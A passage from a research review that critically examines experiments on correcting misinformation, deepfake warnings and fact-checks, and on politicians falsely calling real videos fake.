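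Several differences between the studies could explain the mixed results. A voter choosing among many candidates can reject one on a faint suspicion, whereas a reader forming an impression of John has no reason to do so. Accusations against politicians may also be easier to believe, which could have led some participants to doubt the refutation. Mickelberg and colleagues suggest that the kind of accusation and what readers know about the person's social group may matter too. No experiment has yet tested these possibilities against each other. A refuted accusation may still harm a person's reputation, but it does not always do so, and the harm to the candidates in Cohen and colleagues' research was modest after half an hour.

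### A week and a month later

Most of the experiments so far tested people within an hour of the correction, but Wahlheim and colleagues followed their participants for longer. Participants rated the accuracy of true and false news headlines from 1 to 4, read corrections or confirmations, and rated the headlines again. One group of 351 people came back after a week and another of 369 after a month.

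The headlines came from fact-checking websites and resembled social media posts. One false headline claimed that the price of petrol had risen by 25% in the first half of 2018, when it had risen by 15%. The researchers corrected such headlines in three ways:

- **Retraction:** repeat the false figure and label it false.
- **Truth only:** give the true figure and label it true.
- **Fuller correction:** show the false figure with its label, then the true figure with its label.

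All three corrections reduced belief immediately. The retraction initially worked as well as the fuller correction, and both did better than giving only the true figure. Ratings of the false headlines then rose again after every kind of correction, an effect called belief regression. A week later, the fuller correction was clearly the most effective and the retraction was second. After a month, the fuller correction was still the most effective, but the retraction was no better than the true figure alone. Even then, people rated all the corrected headlines as less accurate than uncorrected false headlines (*d* of at least 0.20).

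The fuller correction may have worked better partly because it stayed on screen for 16 seconds, while the others stayed for eight. The order of a correction's parts seems to matter less. *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation* reports two experiments with 1,046 people on a popular format that puts the false claim between two statements of the truth. It worked no better than stating the false claim first and the facts afterwards, even after two weeks. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) state a similar conclusion in their title, *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*.

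Remembering the correction mattered much more over these longer periods than in the warehouse experiments. When participants were certain both on the first day and a month later that they had seen a headline corrected, their belief in it stayed low. When they were certain only on the first day, belief returned to its original level. This supports the idea that people need to recall a correction to use it. But participants rated a headline's accuracy and their memory of its correction on the same screen, so some may have concluded that a headline had not been corrected because it seemed true.

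The same caution applies to the few signs of backfire in this study. When participants did not recognise the correction at either test, they sometimes rated the false headline more accurate than they had at the start. This happened after corrections that gave only the true figure and, a month later, after retractions. These cases are a selected minority, and on average every kind of correction helped.

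The effect of confirming a true report also fades. Participants who read that a true headline was accurate raised their ratings sharply (*d* > 1), but they had lost part of that gain after a week and more of it after a month. This is the closest evidence from these experiments on the opposite error, in which people reject something genuine, but it is only partly comparable because nobody had told the participants that the true headlines were false. It still suggests that a viewer who hears once that a video is authentic may grow less sure of it over the following weeks.

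Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, reached a more encouraging conclusion. In a May 2020 study, readers of an Irish news website each saw two of four invented stories about COVID-19. One story claimed that the national contact-tracing app's programmers had worked with Cambridge Analytica, a company associated with the misuse of personal data. At the end, the researchers showed each participant the same two stories again, explained that both were invented and gave accurate information on the subject. A week later, 1,547 of the participants rated all four stories.

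Participants' average rating of the invented stories had fallen from 28.9 to 20.6 on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated the debunked stories slightly lower than the ones they were seeing for the first time (18.9 against 22.1), so by that comparison none of the false belief had survived. Participants were more likely to have false memories of news events from the debunked stories, but many remembered an event without believing that it had happened. Belief in the story about the app was the most persistent. About 22% of participants still believed it even after a second debriefing at the end of the follow-up.

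This conflicts with belief regression less than it seems to. Greene and Murphy measured belief before the debriefing and a week after it, but not immediately after it. Their results would be the same if belief had dropped to 10 at first and then risen to 19 by the end of the week. Both studies found that people believed corrected claims less a week later than they would have without a correction, or at least less than they had at first. Only Wahlheim and colleagues also measured belief immediately after the correction, which is necessary to detect a partial return.

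The comparison with unfamiliar stories also has a weakness. Everyone in the follow-up had been debriefed, because the researchers did not want to leave anyone misinformed during a pandemic. Participants rated even the new invented stories as less true than people had rated such stories in the original study, so the debriefing had probably made them more suspicious in general. Fewer than half of the 4,228 people who completed the original study also completed the follow-up, and those who did may have been the ones who trusted the researchers most.

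The debriefing may also have been a better correction. Participants had only two false stories to remember, while those in the headline study saw corrections or confirmations of 36 headlines in a row. The debriefed participants heard the truth from the people who had invented the stories, so they had little reason to doubt the source, and they learned why the stories had been written. A fact-checker who exposes an anonymous deepfake can seldom provide a confession from its maker, and viewers who scroll past a "fake" label among dozens of other posts are more like the participants in the headline study.

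## Experiments in which a fake video is labelled fake

A deepfake appears to show a person making a claim, whereas a written report only tells readers that the person made it. To accept that the video is fake, viewers have to set aside what they saw and heard. Most researchers who have tested how well people do this labelled the video before showing it, so they tested warnings. Fewer have tested corrections given afterwards.

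### Two false confessions

Clark and Lewandowsky ran three experiments, the first two with the bribery video described in the first section. In November 2022, 75 Americans read the specific warning and watched the deepfake, while a control group of 100 watched the version without an audible confession. In April 2023, the researchers divided another 275 Americans into seven groups. Six watched either the real video or the deepfake, with no warning, a general warning or a specific one, and the seventh was a control group. Everyone rated whether the official, John Carter, was guilty of a crime, from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), and explained the rating in their own words.

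The third experiment, in September 2024, used a different story and technique. In the video, a vegan influencer called Amelia Palmer confesses to her followers that someone saw her eating meat. An actor played Palmer in the real version, and the researchers generated the deepfake from a three-minute recording of the same actor telling an unrelated story. The 223 participants, all in the UK, watched one of the two versions with either a specific warning or no warning.

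The table shows the share of each group who judged the person guilty and gave the content of the video as a reason.

| Experiment and video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: deepfake of the official | – | – | 53.3% |
| 2: deepfake of the official | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| 2: real video of the official | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| 3: deepfake of the influencer | 87.5% | – | 56.0% |
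| 3: real video of the influencer | 83.3% | – | 78.9% |

In the control groups, who could not hear the confession, the share was 12.0% in the first experiment and 10.4% in the second. The third had no control group, so it did not measure how many people would have suspected Palmer without hearing her confess.

The specific warning helped, but about half of the people who read it still relied on the deepfake to judge the person guilty. By the survival measure from the first section, 48% of the deepfake's effect survived the specific warning in the second experiment. The average guilt ratings give a lower figure, 37%. They were 2.14 without a warning, 0.62 with the specific warning and −0.29 in the control group. The two figures differ because the table counts "maybe yes" the same as "definitely yes", so it doesn't show when the warning only made people less certain. Both figures are rough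 because each group had only 34 to 48 people. The warned group and the control group differed by a *d* of 0.60, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 1.05.

In the first experiment, warned viewers also rated Carter much less suitable for public office than the control group did (*d* = 1.02), a difference about as large as the difference in how guilty they judged him (*d* = 0.96).

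The specific warning was false for people who watched a real video. In the second experiment, many of them believed it, and their average guilt rating was 1.29, compared with 2.18 among people who saw the same video without a warning. In the third experiment, most viewers of the real video did not believe the warning. Their average guilt rating was 1.56, compared with 2.00 without a warning, a difference that could be due to chance.

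### Why a general warning lowered guilt ratings

The general warning lowered the average guilt rating for the deepfake from 2.14 to 0.73, almost as much as the specific warning did. It also lowered the rating for the real video, from 2.18 to 1.49. But it did not increase viewers' belief that either video was a deepfake. On the same seven-point scale, that belief averaged 0.27 without a warning and 0.18 with the general one for the deepfake, and 0.33 and −0.18 for the real video. Neither change was statistically significant.

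This is odd, because a warning about deepfakes ought to change belief in the bribe by making the video seem less authentic. Clark and Lewandowsky suggest that the general warning creates what an earlier study called "generalized uncertainty". Someone who has just read that videos can be faked may decide that no video is good enough evidence of a crime, without deciding that this one is fake. They would then answer "impossible to say" when asked about guilt, which would pull the average towards zero.

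The questionnaire may also be part of the explanation. Unwarned viewers probably first thought about deepfakes when asked "Do you think the video is a deepfake?", which came after the question about guilt. If the deepfake question acted as a general warning and made them suspicious, they would have rated guilt before becoming suspicious and fakeness afterwards, so the two groups would differ on guilt but not on fakeness. The unwarned viewers' ratings fit this explanation, because they were close to "impossible to say" for both videos. An experiment could test it by asking some viewers only about guilt and others only about fakeness.

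Under either explanation, the general warning makes people doubt genuine evidence. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend not using such warnings at all, and this seems right wherever most videos are real.

### Viewers who accepted the warning

Most viewers believed the specific warning, though some may have relied on the deepfake because they did not. The share who said the video was a deepfake was 69% in the first experiment, 82% in the second and 60% in the third. Clark and Lewandowsky analysed these viewers separately, along with those in the second experiment who concluded that the video was fake after reading only the general warning. Between 45% and 54% of this group, depending on the experiment, still judged the person guilty because of the video.

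Some of the people counted as believing the warning were unsure, because the researchers counted "maybe yes" along with "definitely yes". Those viewers had good reason to keep some belief in the bribe. But if their doubt were the main reason people who accepted the warning still thought Carter was guilty, people who rejected it should have rated him as guiltier, and in the first experiment they did not. The whole warned group gave an average guilt rating of 0.87, and so did the 52 people in it who accepted the warning, so the other 23 must have averaged about the same. Whether viewers thought the video was fake seems to have made no difference to whether they thought Carter was guilty.

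Viewers also tended to check the video for themselves. Those who thought the deepfake was fake more often cited something in the video, such as a visual defect, than the warning as their reason (80% versus 20% in the third experiment). Clark and Lewandowsky take this as a sign that people do not fully trust such warnings. In the second experiment, unwarned viewers found the deepfake no more suspicious than the real video, so warned viewers probably noticed the defects because the warning made them look. As deepfakes improve, viewers who look for defects and find none may decide that the warning is wrong.

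### Whether the fictional story explains the result

Clark and Lewandowsky say they cannot rule out another explanation, which they call "nested fiction". Participants had to judge John Carter, a fictional man in an invented situation, from a video that was fake even within the story. Some may have lost track of what counted as evidence.

The researchers offer two reasons to think it was not a serious problem. One is that people readily judge characters in films, and few would call a character innocent of a crime on screen just because the film is fiction. But this comparison also supports the opposite conclusion, because in a film the scene itself makes the character guilty. A participant who watched the bar scene as if it were a film would say that Carter was guilty however the researchers had made the video, without making a mistake about real evidence.

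Their other reason is that participants' written explanations dealt with the evidence inside the story and showed no confusion about its structure. However, someone who treated the video as part of the story would not feel confused. They would write something like "He admitted that he took the money", an answer that Clark and Lewandowsky quote as an example of relying on the video. Someone could write that after forgetting the warning, after rejecting it, or because they thought the confession was what happened in the story.

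The first experiment also showed some sign of confusion. Participants understood the question "Do you think the video shows what actually happened?" in so many ways that the researchers set the answers aside. Some thought it was about the noise covering the words, others about the difference between describing a bribe and showing one, and others about whether Carter was telling the truth.

The fictional setting could explain why some participants still called Carter guilty after the warning, especially as their answers in the first experiment had so little to do with whether they thought the video was fake. The share of the effect that remained after the warning is therefore better read as an upper estimate of how far people rely on a video they know to be fake. The setting cannot explain all the results, because the warning made a large difference, and it would have made none if all the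 participants had treated the confession as a fact of the story.

### A fake witness

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), whose team includes Clark and Lewandowsky, removed part of this ambiguity in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*. Participants first read a briefing of about 400 words on a hit-and-run accident. It covered the crash, the injured woman and her family, and included a comment from a local politician, Christian Whittaker, on how dangerous the road is. A control group received only the briefing. Everyone else then watched a 53-second deepfake of a woman on a podcast who claims that she saw Whittaker drive the car away. Before watching, some of them read that the video "has been flagged as a deepfake" and that its content was likely to be false.

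This design has several advantages over the bribery experiments. The accused man is not in the video, so viewers do not see him confess or do anything wrong. They can think about the accident without the video, and the control group shows what people conclude from the briefing alone. The final questionnaire also asked about other things, such as whether the police had handled the case well, to make the study's purpose less obvious. Each of the two experiments had 1,250 UK participants, about 250 per group, so the results are much less likely to be due to chance.

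In both experiments, warned viewers thought Whittaker less guilty than unwarned viewers did, but guiltier than the control group did. The warning changed beliefs about the video more than beliefs about Whittaker. In the first experiment, leaving aside variation due to the other factors, the warning accounted for about 27% of the variation in how fake the video seemed and 13% of the variation in guilt ratings.

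Whittaker is a fictional politician, though, who appears in the briefing for no obvious reason before a witness names him. Anyone used to detective stories might conclude that he did it, whatever they thought of the video. Spearing and colleagues suggest that participants kept using the accusation because the story has no other suspect. The content was also labelled only "likely" to be false, so a careful reader should keep a little suspicion of Whittaker. Spearing and colleagues chose this wording because real warnings are seldom certain, but it makes it harder to tell how much of the remaining belief was a mistake.

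The team mainly wanted to find out whether a warning works better when viewers also have reason to distrust the person on screen. In the first experiment they varied the woman's accent. Earlier research had found that listeners tend to trust foreign accents less, so they expected British participants to discount the accusation more when she had an Indian accent. Instead, by a small margin, participants found the Indian-accented version more reliable, less likely to be fake and more incriminating. One possible reason is that they noticed oddities in the artificial voice more easily when the accent was familiar. In the groups without a warning, people who found the British-accented video more fake also tended to think Whittaker less guilty (*r* = −0.24). This link was weaker and not statistically significant for the Indian-accented video.

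In the second experiment, a voiceover before the podcast clip introduced the woman either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with old convictions for fraud. Both the warning and the bad reputation lowered guilt ratings, but the deepfake's effect on viewers who received both was still about half as large as its effect on unwarned viewers who had heard that she was a doctor.

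The warning also made a smaller difference when the witness had a bad reputation. This is not very surprising, because viewers who already distrust a witness have less belief to lose, and once they accept that nobody spoke the words, the speaker's reputation should no longer matter. The warning may also have made viewers doubt the voiceover that introduced the witness, since warned viewers trusted it less than unwarned viewers did, and trusted the flattering version least. For viewers who heard that the witness was a doctor, the warning could therefore have cast doubt on both the accusation and her good reputation.

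Spearing and colleagues do not recommend discrediting people who appear in deepfakes, who may be real and have said nothing wrong. Their results are more useful as evidence that, even in a big sample with a proper baseline, the video still has a large effect on viewers who get only the warning.

### Fact-checks after the video

Experiments with real politicians avoid the problem of nested fiction, because viewers know that the person exists and has a record outside the study. Petrova described one such experiment, which Hameleers, van der Meer, Tulin and Dobber report in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). In 2021 they recruited more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands and surveyed them three times, at the start, two days later and three days after that.

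American participants watched either a genuine political address or a deepfake in which Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, sympathises with the people who stormed the US Capitol. Dutch participants watched a genuine address or a deepfake of Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, attacking immigration in extreme terms. Some participants read general advice on spotting false news before the video. Others watched the video and immediately afterwards read a fact-check that refuted its statements point by point.

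Participants found the deepfakes far less believable than the genuine addresses, but still thought less of Pelosi and Buma after watching the deepfakes. Opinions fell most among the politicians' own supporters, probably because opponents already rated them very low. The fact-check further lowered belief in the videos but did not improve opinions of the politicians. The general advice had almost no effect on belief or opinions.

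The fact-checks may have failed because most viewers who thought less of Pelosi already doubted that she had made the speech, so more proof that it was fake would not help. Perhaps the video left them with an unpleasant association with her even though they didn't believe it. The content of the fact-checks may also matter. Refuting a speech point by point shows that its claims are wrong, but viewers also need to know that Pelosi never gave it. If the fact-checks concentrated on the claims, they may have given the impression that she had made false statements and journalists had to correct them.

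The damage had largely faded by the end of the week even though the correction had failed, which is the reverse of belief regression. The fading might be slower outside an experiment, because people can come across the same video repeatedly. When American participants saw the deepfake twice, it did more harm to Pelosi's reputation, though they found it no more believable.

*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports a more hopeful result for fact-checks. In an experiment with 2,085 people, fake videos implicated an innocent politician in a scandal involving sex, corruption or prejudice. Viewers thought and felt worse about the politician and were less willing to vote for them. A journalistic fact-check greatly reduced this harm and in some cases eliminated it.

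No experiment has tested why these results differ, but the kind of accusation may explain it. A corruption scandal depends on whether the politician did something, and a fact-check can settle that. Most viewers already doubted that Pelosi and Buma held the opinions in the fake videos, so something other than a factual belief probably lowered their ratings. If so, fact-checks should protect reputations best when the fake is convincing and makes a specific accusation. They may do less when a fake merely makes someone look ridiculous or extreme.

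### Remembering which videos were fake

A label can help later only if people remember which video it belonged to. Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, showed 204 people 51 short clips of Joe Biden, then the US president. The researchers had made 27 of the clips as deepfakes, and the other 24 were real. A label under each clip identified it as an "actual video" or a "Deepfake". After questionnaires about their personality and politics, participants read the statements from the clips and tried to remember the label on each.

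Every clip in this experiment had an accurate label, and participants correctly remembered 93.8% of the deepfakes as fake and 84.2% of the real clips as real. They were more likely to misremember a real statement as fake (about 16%) than a fake one as real (6%).

Guessing may explain part of the high scores. Some of the fake statements were outlandish, such as a proposal to give the White House a more politically correct name, so a participant who had forgotten the label could have guessed that they were fake. People who found the fake statements more believable were worse at telling fake statements from real ones (*r* = −0.37). No group saw the clips unlabelled, so there is no way to tell how many answers came from the labels. Participants also took the test in the same session as they saw the clips, and the headline study in the previous section found that memory for corrections fades considerably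 over a month.

The second half of the paper's title also overstates the evidence. Tenhundfeld and colleagues directly compared people who liked Biden with people who disliked him, and found no statistically clear difference in how well the two groups remembered the labels. Dislike of Biden predicted better memory for the deepfakes only in an analysis that chose among many possible predictors.

More reassuringly, participants liked Biden as much after watching the clips as before, even though he had appeared to say 27 things he never said, including that politicians sometimes have to lie to win elections. This differs from the result for Pelosi, perhaps because the label was on the screen while people watched, because the clips were short and crude, or because real clips of Biden appeared among them.

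Remembering that a video is fake does not necessarily erase the impression it left. Clark, Nash and colleagues (2012), in *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, demonstrated this with doctored videos of the participants themselves. (The first author is Andrew Clark, not the Simon Clark of the bribery experiments.) Twenty people copied simple actions, such as clapping or saluting, on camera. Two days later they watched the recording, into which the researchers had edited two actions the participants had never performed. Participants then rated on an eight-point scale how strongly they believed they had performed each action and how strongly they remembered doing so. Four hours later the researchers revealed which clips were fake and asked for the ratings again.

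| | Before the truth | After the truth | Actions never performed or shown, after the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the fake actions | 5.93 | 2.63 | 2.83 |
| Memory of the fake actions | 5.78 | 3.73 | 2.55 |

Belief in the fake actions fell to the level for actions that participants had neither performed nor seen in the video. Memory of them fell less. About a third of the video's effect on memory remained, though that figure is very uncertain because there were so few participants. People may likewise keep a vivid memory of an official confessing in a bar while knowing that it never happened.

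This matters if the memory outlasts the correction. Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025), in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, discuss a possible "sleeper effect", in which people at first remember a message along with the reason to reject it, then forget the connection, so the message becomes more persuasive over time. They reviewed 22 studies of how deepfakes affect viewers, published up to April 2024, and none followed participants beyond a single session. The damage to Pelosi and Buma faded, which is some evidence against a sleeper effect, at least within a week.

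### Deepfakes compared with other false media

If people correct their beliefs about videos in the same way as their beliefs about texts, the large literature on written corrections applies to deepfakes too. Most experiments have not found deepfakes to be consistently more persuasive than other formats, which weakens one reason to doubt that it applies. Only six of the studies that Ching and colleagues reviewed compared deepfakes with another format. Two found that people rated the same false message as more vivid and credible when it came as a deepfake. The other four found no advantage over text, two for credibility and two for false memories. One of these four, *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation* (Hameleers, 2024), also tested videos faked with ordinary editing and found those no more credible either.

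The largest comparison is *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025), by Barari, Lucas and Munger. A summary called *Deepfakes Fool Voters* gives the sample as 5,750 Americans, who saw or heard invented scandals about public officials as deepfakes, audio recordings or text headlines. The deepfakes were no more convincing than the other formats. They also did not provoke significantly stronger reactions than ordinary campaign attack ads, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The paper also reports that giving people information about deepfakes, or prompting them to think about accuracy, sometimes reduced the effects, but only somewhat.

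Memory experiments give similar results, with exceptions. In *Deepfake false memories* (2022), Murphy and Flynn gave 682 people invented news stories as text, as text with a photograph or as text with a deepfake. Some participants claimed to remember the events, but the deepfake did not consistently increase their number. Lero's *Deepfake videos prompt false memories of films in half of participants* reports a later study that used clips from film remakes that do not exist. About half of the participants falsely remembered the films, and written descriptions produced false memories about as often as deepfakes did. *Face/Off*, the paper on that study, describes remembering as inferring where a mental image came from, which may explain the result. A reader who imagines a scene can later mistake the image for a memory, just as a viewer can.

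Better deepfakes may create more false memories. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a study in which an undergraduate with no special training made deepfakes of two Irish politicians. Among 443 participants, 6% falsely remembered the invented event after reading about it, 14% after an audio or video deepfake, and 25% after a deepfake made with a paid service. The fakes made people less willing to vote for one of the politicians, Simon Harris, but had no effect on support for the other, Mary Lou McDonald. When the researchers asked whether any of the stories were false, more than three quarters of participants picked out the fake ones, but a third also called a true story fake.

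Dan's experiment is a clearer exception, because the fake videos damaged the politician but the text-only versions did not. It made no difference whether the videos were deepfakes or cruder edits. So any special effect of these fakes may come from the video rather than the AI.

None of this directly shows whether a deepfake is harder to correct than a text, because a message can be equally believable in two formats and still affect people differently after it is corrected. A small clue comes from Murphy and Flynn's first memory experiment, in which participants learned at the end that some of the stories might be false and had to say which. According to 1cademy's study notes, *Experiment 1 in "Deepfake False Memories" Results* (2021), they were as likely to identify a fake story whether they had read it, seen it with a photograph or watched it as a deepfake.

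## Experiments in which a real video is called fake

Clark and Lewandowsky showed people a false "deepfake" warning before their genuine bribery video, and many viewers believed the warning and thought the official less guilty. A politician who wants to discredit a damaging video usually has to do so after people have watched it, and a few experiments have tested accusations made at that point.

### A false fact-check of a real speech

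In *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, Hameleers and Marquart (2023) showed 788 Dutch adults an authentic clip of Frans Timmermans, then a senior member of the European Commission. In the clip, he calls on EU countries to act together against climate change under the Green Deal, the EU's climate programme. The clip had only about 3,000 views on YouTube, and participants did not recognise it.

The researchers then wrote two false fact-checks in the style of online news articles. In one, participants read that the video was a deepfake, that its makers had used AI to put words in Timmermans's mouth, and that "the climate lobby" was behind it. In the other, they read only that some of the claims in the video were inaccurate and that nobody could verify the evidence for them. Two groups each read one of the articles straight after the video, two more did so three days later, and a fifth read neither.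 Everyone rated the video's credibility from 1 to 7 on both occasions.

On the first day, both articles lowered the video's credibility by similar amounts. In a pretest with 108 people, the video scored 4.37 for credibility without a fact-check, 3.84 after the article calling it inaccurate and 3.78 after the article calling it fake.

The main experiment also shows how much such averages can vary by chance. On the first day, three groups had watched the same video without a fact-check, so their ratings should have matched, yet two differed significantly. People who read the deepfake accusation rated the video clearly lower than two of these three groups did, but Hameleers and Marquart do not report a clear difference from the third. People who read the milder accusation rated it lower than all three groups did.

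Participants found the deepfake accusation less believable than the milder one (3.30 against 4.04 in the pretest), but it did about as much damage. Hameleers and Marquart suggest that any accusation, however severe, can make people stop trusting a video by default. Another explanation, based on the rational account, is that a deepfake would be worthless as a record of what Timmermans said, whereas a few inaccurate claims would leave most of the speech intact. A small chance that the video is a deepfake may therefore reasonably lower someone's trust as much as a larger chance that it contains inaccurate claims.

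Hameleers and Marquart measured credibility as the average of five ratings, which they treat as covering both accuracy and authenticity. The drop in credibility therefore doesn't show how many viewers came to think AI had generated the speech. Some may have accepted that Timmermans said the words but trusted them less.

### Three days later

Three days later, people who had read a false fact-check straight after the video rated the video about the same as they had at first, and still clearly lower than people who had read no fact-check. Ratings in the group without a fact-check had also fallen slightly by then, and the comparison takes that into account.

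Hameleers and Marquart expected a fact-check to do less harm if it came three days after the video. But people who read it after the delay rated the video even lower than those who read it immediately. The researchers report no significance test for this comparison, and part of the gap must come from the general decline in ratings. The evidence is too weak to conclude that delayed accusations do more harm, but it gives no sign that a delay of a few days protects a genuine video.

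Support for the Green Deal did not differ significantly between the groups on either day. One reason may be that people had made up their minds about climate policy long before. Their views on the urgency of climate change correlated very strongly with their support for the Green Deal (*r* = 0.80), which left little room for one short speech to change that support. Every participant also watched the speech, so the experiment can't show whether it raised support in the first place. If it didn't, discrediting it could not lower support.

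So this result is weak evidence that falsely calling a real video fake doesn't change people's wider opinions. Someone's view of the Green Deal depends on many things besides Timmermans. But belief that a particular official took a bribe may depend almost entirely on one recording, so doubting the recording should make people doubt the bribe too.

On the first day, the false fact-checks lowered the video's credibility most among participants who agreed with Timmermans that climate change is urgent. Hameleers and Marquart had predicted the opposite, based on research on motivated reasoning. They suggest that these participants cared more about getting the facts right. Sceptics may also have rated the video low already, so their ratings had less room to fall. The pattern was no longer statistically clear after three days.

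### When the politician makes the accusation

A politician in trouble has an obvious motive to lie about a video, unlike an apparently neutral fact-checker. In *The Liar’s Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether such a politician gains anything by claiming that a true story is false. They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans between February 2021 and November 2022, using real scandals over offensive or embarrassing remarks by four former politicians, two from each main party.

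Participants read a report of the remarks or, in two of the experiments, watched a clip of about ten seconds. Some then read a statement that the researchers had invented for the politician, which either stressed how hard it has become to know what is true or blamed political opponents and appealed to supporters for loyalty. A comparison group read no statement. Everyone then said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

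The table gives the gain in support over silence, in standard deviations, for the two experiments that used both text and video.

| Scandal and response | February 2021 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Text, "nobody knows what is true" | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Text, "my opponents are behind this" | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Video, "nobody knows what is true" | No clear gain | No clear gain |
| Video, "my opponents are behind this" | No clear gain | 0.14 |

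Politicians retained more support by lying about a written report than by staying silent. In the first experiment, 44% of participants said they would not support a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32% to 34% when the politician called the story false. Even supporters of the other party were slightly less opposed to a politician who lied. When the report was a video, lying increased support in only one of the four comparisons.

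People's trust in what they can see may explain the difference, but the politicians also made different claims in the two formats. They simply denied the written story, but alleged that the video was a deepfake, which would mean somebody had gone to the trouble of making one. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that viewers may find this less plausible than a plain denial. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of video evidence from the effect of the different claims.

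The experiments also do not explain why blaming opponents worked against video in 2022 but not in 2021. Over that time, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%. Chesney and Citron's theory predicts that greater awareness of deepfakes helps liars.

*Supporting Material for “The Liar’s Dividend”*, a supplement to the article, reports one contrary result: among the other party's supporters, blaming opponents worked better on those less familiar with deepfakes. This exploratory finding about one subgroup doesn't refute the theory, but it fits poorly. The 2022 experiment also took place just after the midterm elections, when party loyalty may have been stronger, and its participants were more careful. About 96% of them passed both attention checks, against 44% in 2021. One positive result from four comparisons is also weak evidence.

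These experiments took place before the public could easily generate convincing video. Most voters in 2021 had only read about AI-generated video. Blaming AI is a much more plausible excuse now, so the weak results for video may understate what a politician could gain today by calling a real video fake.

It is also unclear whether the politicians gained support because people believed them. In three of the experiments, calling the story false had no significant effect on belief in the scandal. Schiff and colleagues suspected that their question was ambiguous, so in the last experiment, which used only text, they asked whether the politician "really said" the words. When the politician had stayed silent, 44% agreed, compared with 35% or 36% after a claim that the story was false. Some people evidently changed their minds about the facts. Others may like a politician who fights back, and proof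 that the story was true would give them no reason to withdraw their support.

### The apology problem

Grohmann, Halle and Appel's *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material* reports a much larger dividend for video. In early 2024, they showed German-speaking volunteers, most of them students, a genuine clip of an American state politician slurring their words during a speech. The politician was either a Republican from Texas or a Democrat from Connecticut. Participants imagined seeing the clip on social media with the claim that the politician was drunk, then read an invented statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

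The 182 people in the final sample rated the politician's leadership ability from 1 to 7. They also rated whether the video was manipulated, from 1 ("not technically manipulated") to 7 ("technically manipulated"), with 4 meaning "undecided".

| Rating and politician | After the deepfake claim | After the apology |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership, Texas | 4.39 | 2.97 |
| Leadership, Connecticut | 4.07 | 3.01 |
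| Manipulation, Texas | 5.21 | 4.09 |
| Manipulation, Connecticut | 4.12 | 3.32 |

A gap of more than a point in leadership is large, but it is the difference between lying and apologising, and an apology has its own effects. Slurred speech has innocent explanations, such as tiredness, illness or medication, and a politician who apologises seems to rule them out.

The experiment had no group in which the Texan politician gave no response, so the published figures can't separate any benefit of the lie from any harm done by the apology. Viewers rated the politician's leadership 4.4 after the lie and 3.0 after the apology. If they would have given 4.4 with no response, the apology caused the whole gap; if they would have given 3.0, the lie did. Any split in between is also possible. Grohmann and colleagues chose the apology as the comparison because, before deepfakes, someone caught on video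 could hardly deny it, and they suggest adding a no-response group in future work.

The study's own analysis hints that the apology matters a good deal. It estimates that about a sixth of the leadership gap (0.20 of 1.22 points) arose because the deepfake claim made people think the video was manipulated. That share should have been larger if the lie had worked mainly by discrediting the video. A sixth is probably an underestimate, because a single question measures suspicion imprecisely, which tends to make such estimates too low. Still, a large part of the gap seems to have little to do with whether viewers thought the video was fake.

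Schiff and colleagues also compared lying with apologising, but only for written scandals. Politicians who claimed the story was misinformation received 0.10 standard deviations more support than those who apologised. In the other text experiments, politicians who made the same claim received on average 0.17 more than those who stayed silent. Although the samples differed, these figures suggest that apologising did not lose politicians any support compared with staying silent. But these politicians conceded little, because participants had just read the remarks they were apologising for, whereas the apology for slurred speech confirmed something that the video had left uncertain.

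The manipulation ratings have the same weakness, because an apology implies that the video is real. The deepfake claim may have made viewers more suspicious, or the apology may have made them less so. Yet people who read the Texan politician's apology were still almost exactly undecided about whether the video was manipulated, even though the politician had just accepted it as real. Slurred speech may look edited, or the definition of deepfakes just before the question may have made everyone wary.

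It is plausible but unproven that politicians can benefit from calling a real video fake. The lie helped them more than silence in one of four tests. It also did better than an apology in the one experiment that compared the two on video, but the result doesn't show how much of the difference came from the lie helping and how much from the admission hurting.

### Taking the accusation back

None of these teams withdrew a false "deepfake" claim about a real video and then measured whether belief in the video recovered. The closest test is in Schiff and colleagues' second experiment, from 2021, which used only text. Some participants read the scandal story and the politician's claim that it was false. Others also read a fact-check that rejected the claim and confirmed the story.

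Without the fact-check, the false claim raised support for the politician by 0.08 standard deviations, a borderline statistically significant gain. With the fact-check, support was about the same as when the politician stayed silent. Schiff and colleagues conclude that fact-checking can eliminate the liar's dividend.

This is encouraging, but the correction had little to eliminate, because the false claim had gained the politician less than half as much support as the same tactic did in the experiments with both formats. The gain was barely significant without the correction and not significant with it, but the difference between the two may be due to chance. Participants also answered within minutes, and the experiment measured support for the politician, which can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to belief in the story.

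The correction also came from a different kind of source. A fact-checker who contradicts a politician is an outsider with no stake in the scandal, so this experiment cannot show how viewers would respond when a platform contradicts itself by withdrawing its own label.

Hameleers and Marquart unintentionally came close to a direct test. At the end of their study, they told all participants which information had been true and which false. In doing so, they retracted the false fact-check they had written and shown to some participants. But they did not ask participants to rate credibility again, so we don't know whether trust in Timmermans's speech recovered.

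Freeze and colleagues (2021), cited by Hameleers and Marquart, tested how a false warning affects memory, which bears on how much withdrawing the warning has to repair. In their experiment, 434 Americans watched a four-minute recording of three short speeches in Congress and then read a news article about them. Some read an entirely accurate article, and half of these readers then saw a warning that some of its information was inaccurate. Participants finally answered 20 questions about what they had seen in the recording.

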